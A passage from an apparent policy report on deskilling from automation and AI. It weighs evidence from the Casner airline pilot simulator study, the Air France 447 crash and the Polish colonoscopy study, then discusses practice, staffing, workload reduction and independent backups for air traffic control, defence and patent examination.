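Airline pilots offer better evidence on whether skills survive when automation does the routine work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours' flying experience, most of it in highly automated aircraft. They flew with different combinations of automation switched off, while a second pilot carried out routine tasks but gave no advice.

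The 16 pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) turned off. Their main weakness was controlling speed when they had to abandon a landing.

The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the route, and asked the pilots to navigate with radio beacons. All 16 had learned to do this, but none had practised it recently without the computer as a reference. The researchers also disabled the system that normally announces instrument failures, then made instruments fail.

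| Task | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
| Avoid a stall warning when all airspeed readings were wrong | 15 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation test without making any of the errors the researchers counted. In the airspeed test, 15 of the 16 pilots diagnosed the fault, but half triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

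During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills only if they follow what the computer is doing instead of letting it run unattended.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot establish it. Nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so some of the errors may reflect skills that were never strong. People who daydream more may also be worse at diagnosing faults for other reasons. The sample was only sixteen volunteers, and pilots in real crews have a colleague who can point out a mistake. But the same pilots did better at handling than at navigation, so general weakness is unlikely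 to explain the whole result. This difference also fits a 1971 study, cited by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their handling skill but lost much of their procedural skill.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed on 1 June 2009 after losing its airspeed readings. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable data, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet while the captain rested.

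The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, so its wings no longer produced enough lift. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute and a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

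The 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the co-pilots had received no training in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. It also criticised the design of the warnings. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept, then started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to bring the warning back.

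The BEA's finding on training suggests that the pilots had never been taught the skill they lacked, although people often cite the accident as proof that automation erodes flying skill. A refresher course cannot restore a skill that pilots never learned. Automation was still partly responsible, because pilots who hardly ever fly by hand at cruising altitude have little chance to learn on the job. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and recovered, so the crash cannot show how most crews would perform.

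### Endoscopists after three months with AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

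Nineteen experienced doctors carried out the examinations. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. This drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

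The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have worked faster, and Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long they spent looking as they withdrew the instrument. Zhou also suspects that differences between the two groups of patients remained after the adjustment.

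Another of the study's results makes the decline harder to interpret. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below their earlier rate without it, though that difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had lost skill, one might expect the software to make up for most of the loss. A change in the patients or the workload would explain why the rates were lower both with and without the software. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

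Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the software was off. That would be a change of habit, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

Later reviews are cautious. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the research inconsistent because a prospective trial found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. The Polish result justifies testing for skill loss elsewhere but is not enough to predict how large any loss will be.

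### No measurements in the three sectors

No published study appears to have tracked whether controllers, weapons operators or patent examiners get worse at working alone after using AI. Studies of pilots and doctors offer some clues about where to look for such a decline.

A controller's work is largely keeping track of positions and anticipating what comes next, the kind of skill that Casner's pilots had lost. Controllers still practise it on every shift, so the people to test are the flow managers who use SMART. Managers at most centres have used it for less than a month, so the FAA could have them plan a simulated day without it now and repeat the exercise in a year. The first test would provide the earlier measurement that Casner and colleagues lacked. The FAA has already extended SMART to all 22 centres, so it can't use later adopters as a comparison group.

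The closest evidence from defence is the Army's admission that some of its Patriot officers' skills had atrophied after years of narrow training. Officers who approve targets nominated by software may face a different problem if they never learned to develop a target from raw intelligence. Patent examiners hired since AI search tools arrived in 2022 could have the same problem, because those who have always started with a ranked list may be better at judging documents than at finding them.

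### Practice, staffing and smaller workloads

Bainbridge recommended regular manual work to keep operators' skills up, and the Polish centres came close to testing this by accident. After the software arrived, doctors still performed 47 per cent of their examinations without it, far more practice than most agencies would schedule. The study does not support the idea that some manual work is enough, because either the doctors' skill declined despite alternating days with and without the software, or it did not decline and there was no loss to prevent.

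What people practise probably matters more than how often. Most of Casner's pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off but left the flight director on, so they moved the controls themselves but followed a computer's guidance. Similarly, an examiner would need to practise searching without the ranked list, not just read the documents more carefully. If examiners searched one application in 20 this way, and that search took eight hours instead of two, the extra six hours would add a modest 1.5 per cent to the 400 hours that an examiner spends on 20 applications.

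Simulators suit work that is too dangerous to practise on real traffic, but the training has to include surprises. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument failures in their airline's regular training did no better in Casner's tests. The researchers suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. The main demand is on staff time. One extra simulator day a year for each of the FAA's 11,000 certified controllers would take about as many working days as 50 full-time controllers work in a year, which is hard to spare when the agency is already short of controllers.

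Extra staff are expensive too. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more people to provide 80 per cent of the automatic system's capacity by hand, around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year. At an estimated £10.75 million a year, they would pay for themselves if they prevented one failure as costly as August 2023's every seven to nine years. The system had run for almost five years before it failed, which makes the expense easier to justify. But the extra staff could not have prevented all the disruption, and NATS argued that manual entry on that scale would introduce too many errors. They would also spend most of their time waiting for a failure, and would need practice themselves.

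The review panel rejected full manual cover for safety and cost reasons. It was more open to having specialist engineers on site during the busy summer months. Covering every hour of the year would take another 102 engineers and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million annually. Calling the manufacturer after one hour instead of four would have cost almost nothing, and might have restored the system before NATS had to limit any flights.

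Plans to reduce the workload have the best evidence behind them, because one kept people safe in a real failure. They work when tasks can be delayed. A military headquarters that lost its targeting software could plan fewer strikes, and a patent office could let its queue grow for a while. But an air-defence crew cannot limit how many missiles are fired at it, and even NATS could not turn back aircraft that were already on their way. Such plans also need rehearsal. Some airports learned of the 2023 failure from the news, and the panel recommended regular exercises involving the whole industry.

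Yuichi Mori, a researcher on the Polish study, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

### Skills that people could give up

Practice takes time away from other work, so an agency should not try to preserve every skill its staff once had. There is little point in training hundreds of people to type flight plans quickly if a second computer can do it. The same could be true of navigating by radio beacon, which none of Casner's pilots had practised recently, provided the aircraft has another way to find its position.

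The backup has to be independent, though. Suppose each of two computers is out of action one day in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if they run the same software, an input that stops one will also stop the other. NATS's two computers had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same code. Air France 447 had a similar weakness, because its airspeed probes were of the same design and iced up at almost the same time.

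NATS uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It told the panel that it had not done the same for flight plans mainly because of the cost of developing and checking a second program. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic provider that had. An agency that wants to let a skill lapse should include the cost of a second program in its comparison with training.

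Even with an independent backup, someone must be able to recognise when the automation has failed, and Casner's results suggest that this is one of the easier skills to lose. An agency should also check whether its other fallback plans depend on the manual skill in question. NATS could safely do without fast manual processing in August 2023 because it could cut traffic to a level its controllers could handle. If those controllers had also lost the ability to separate aircraft themselves, cutting traffic would not have been enough.
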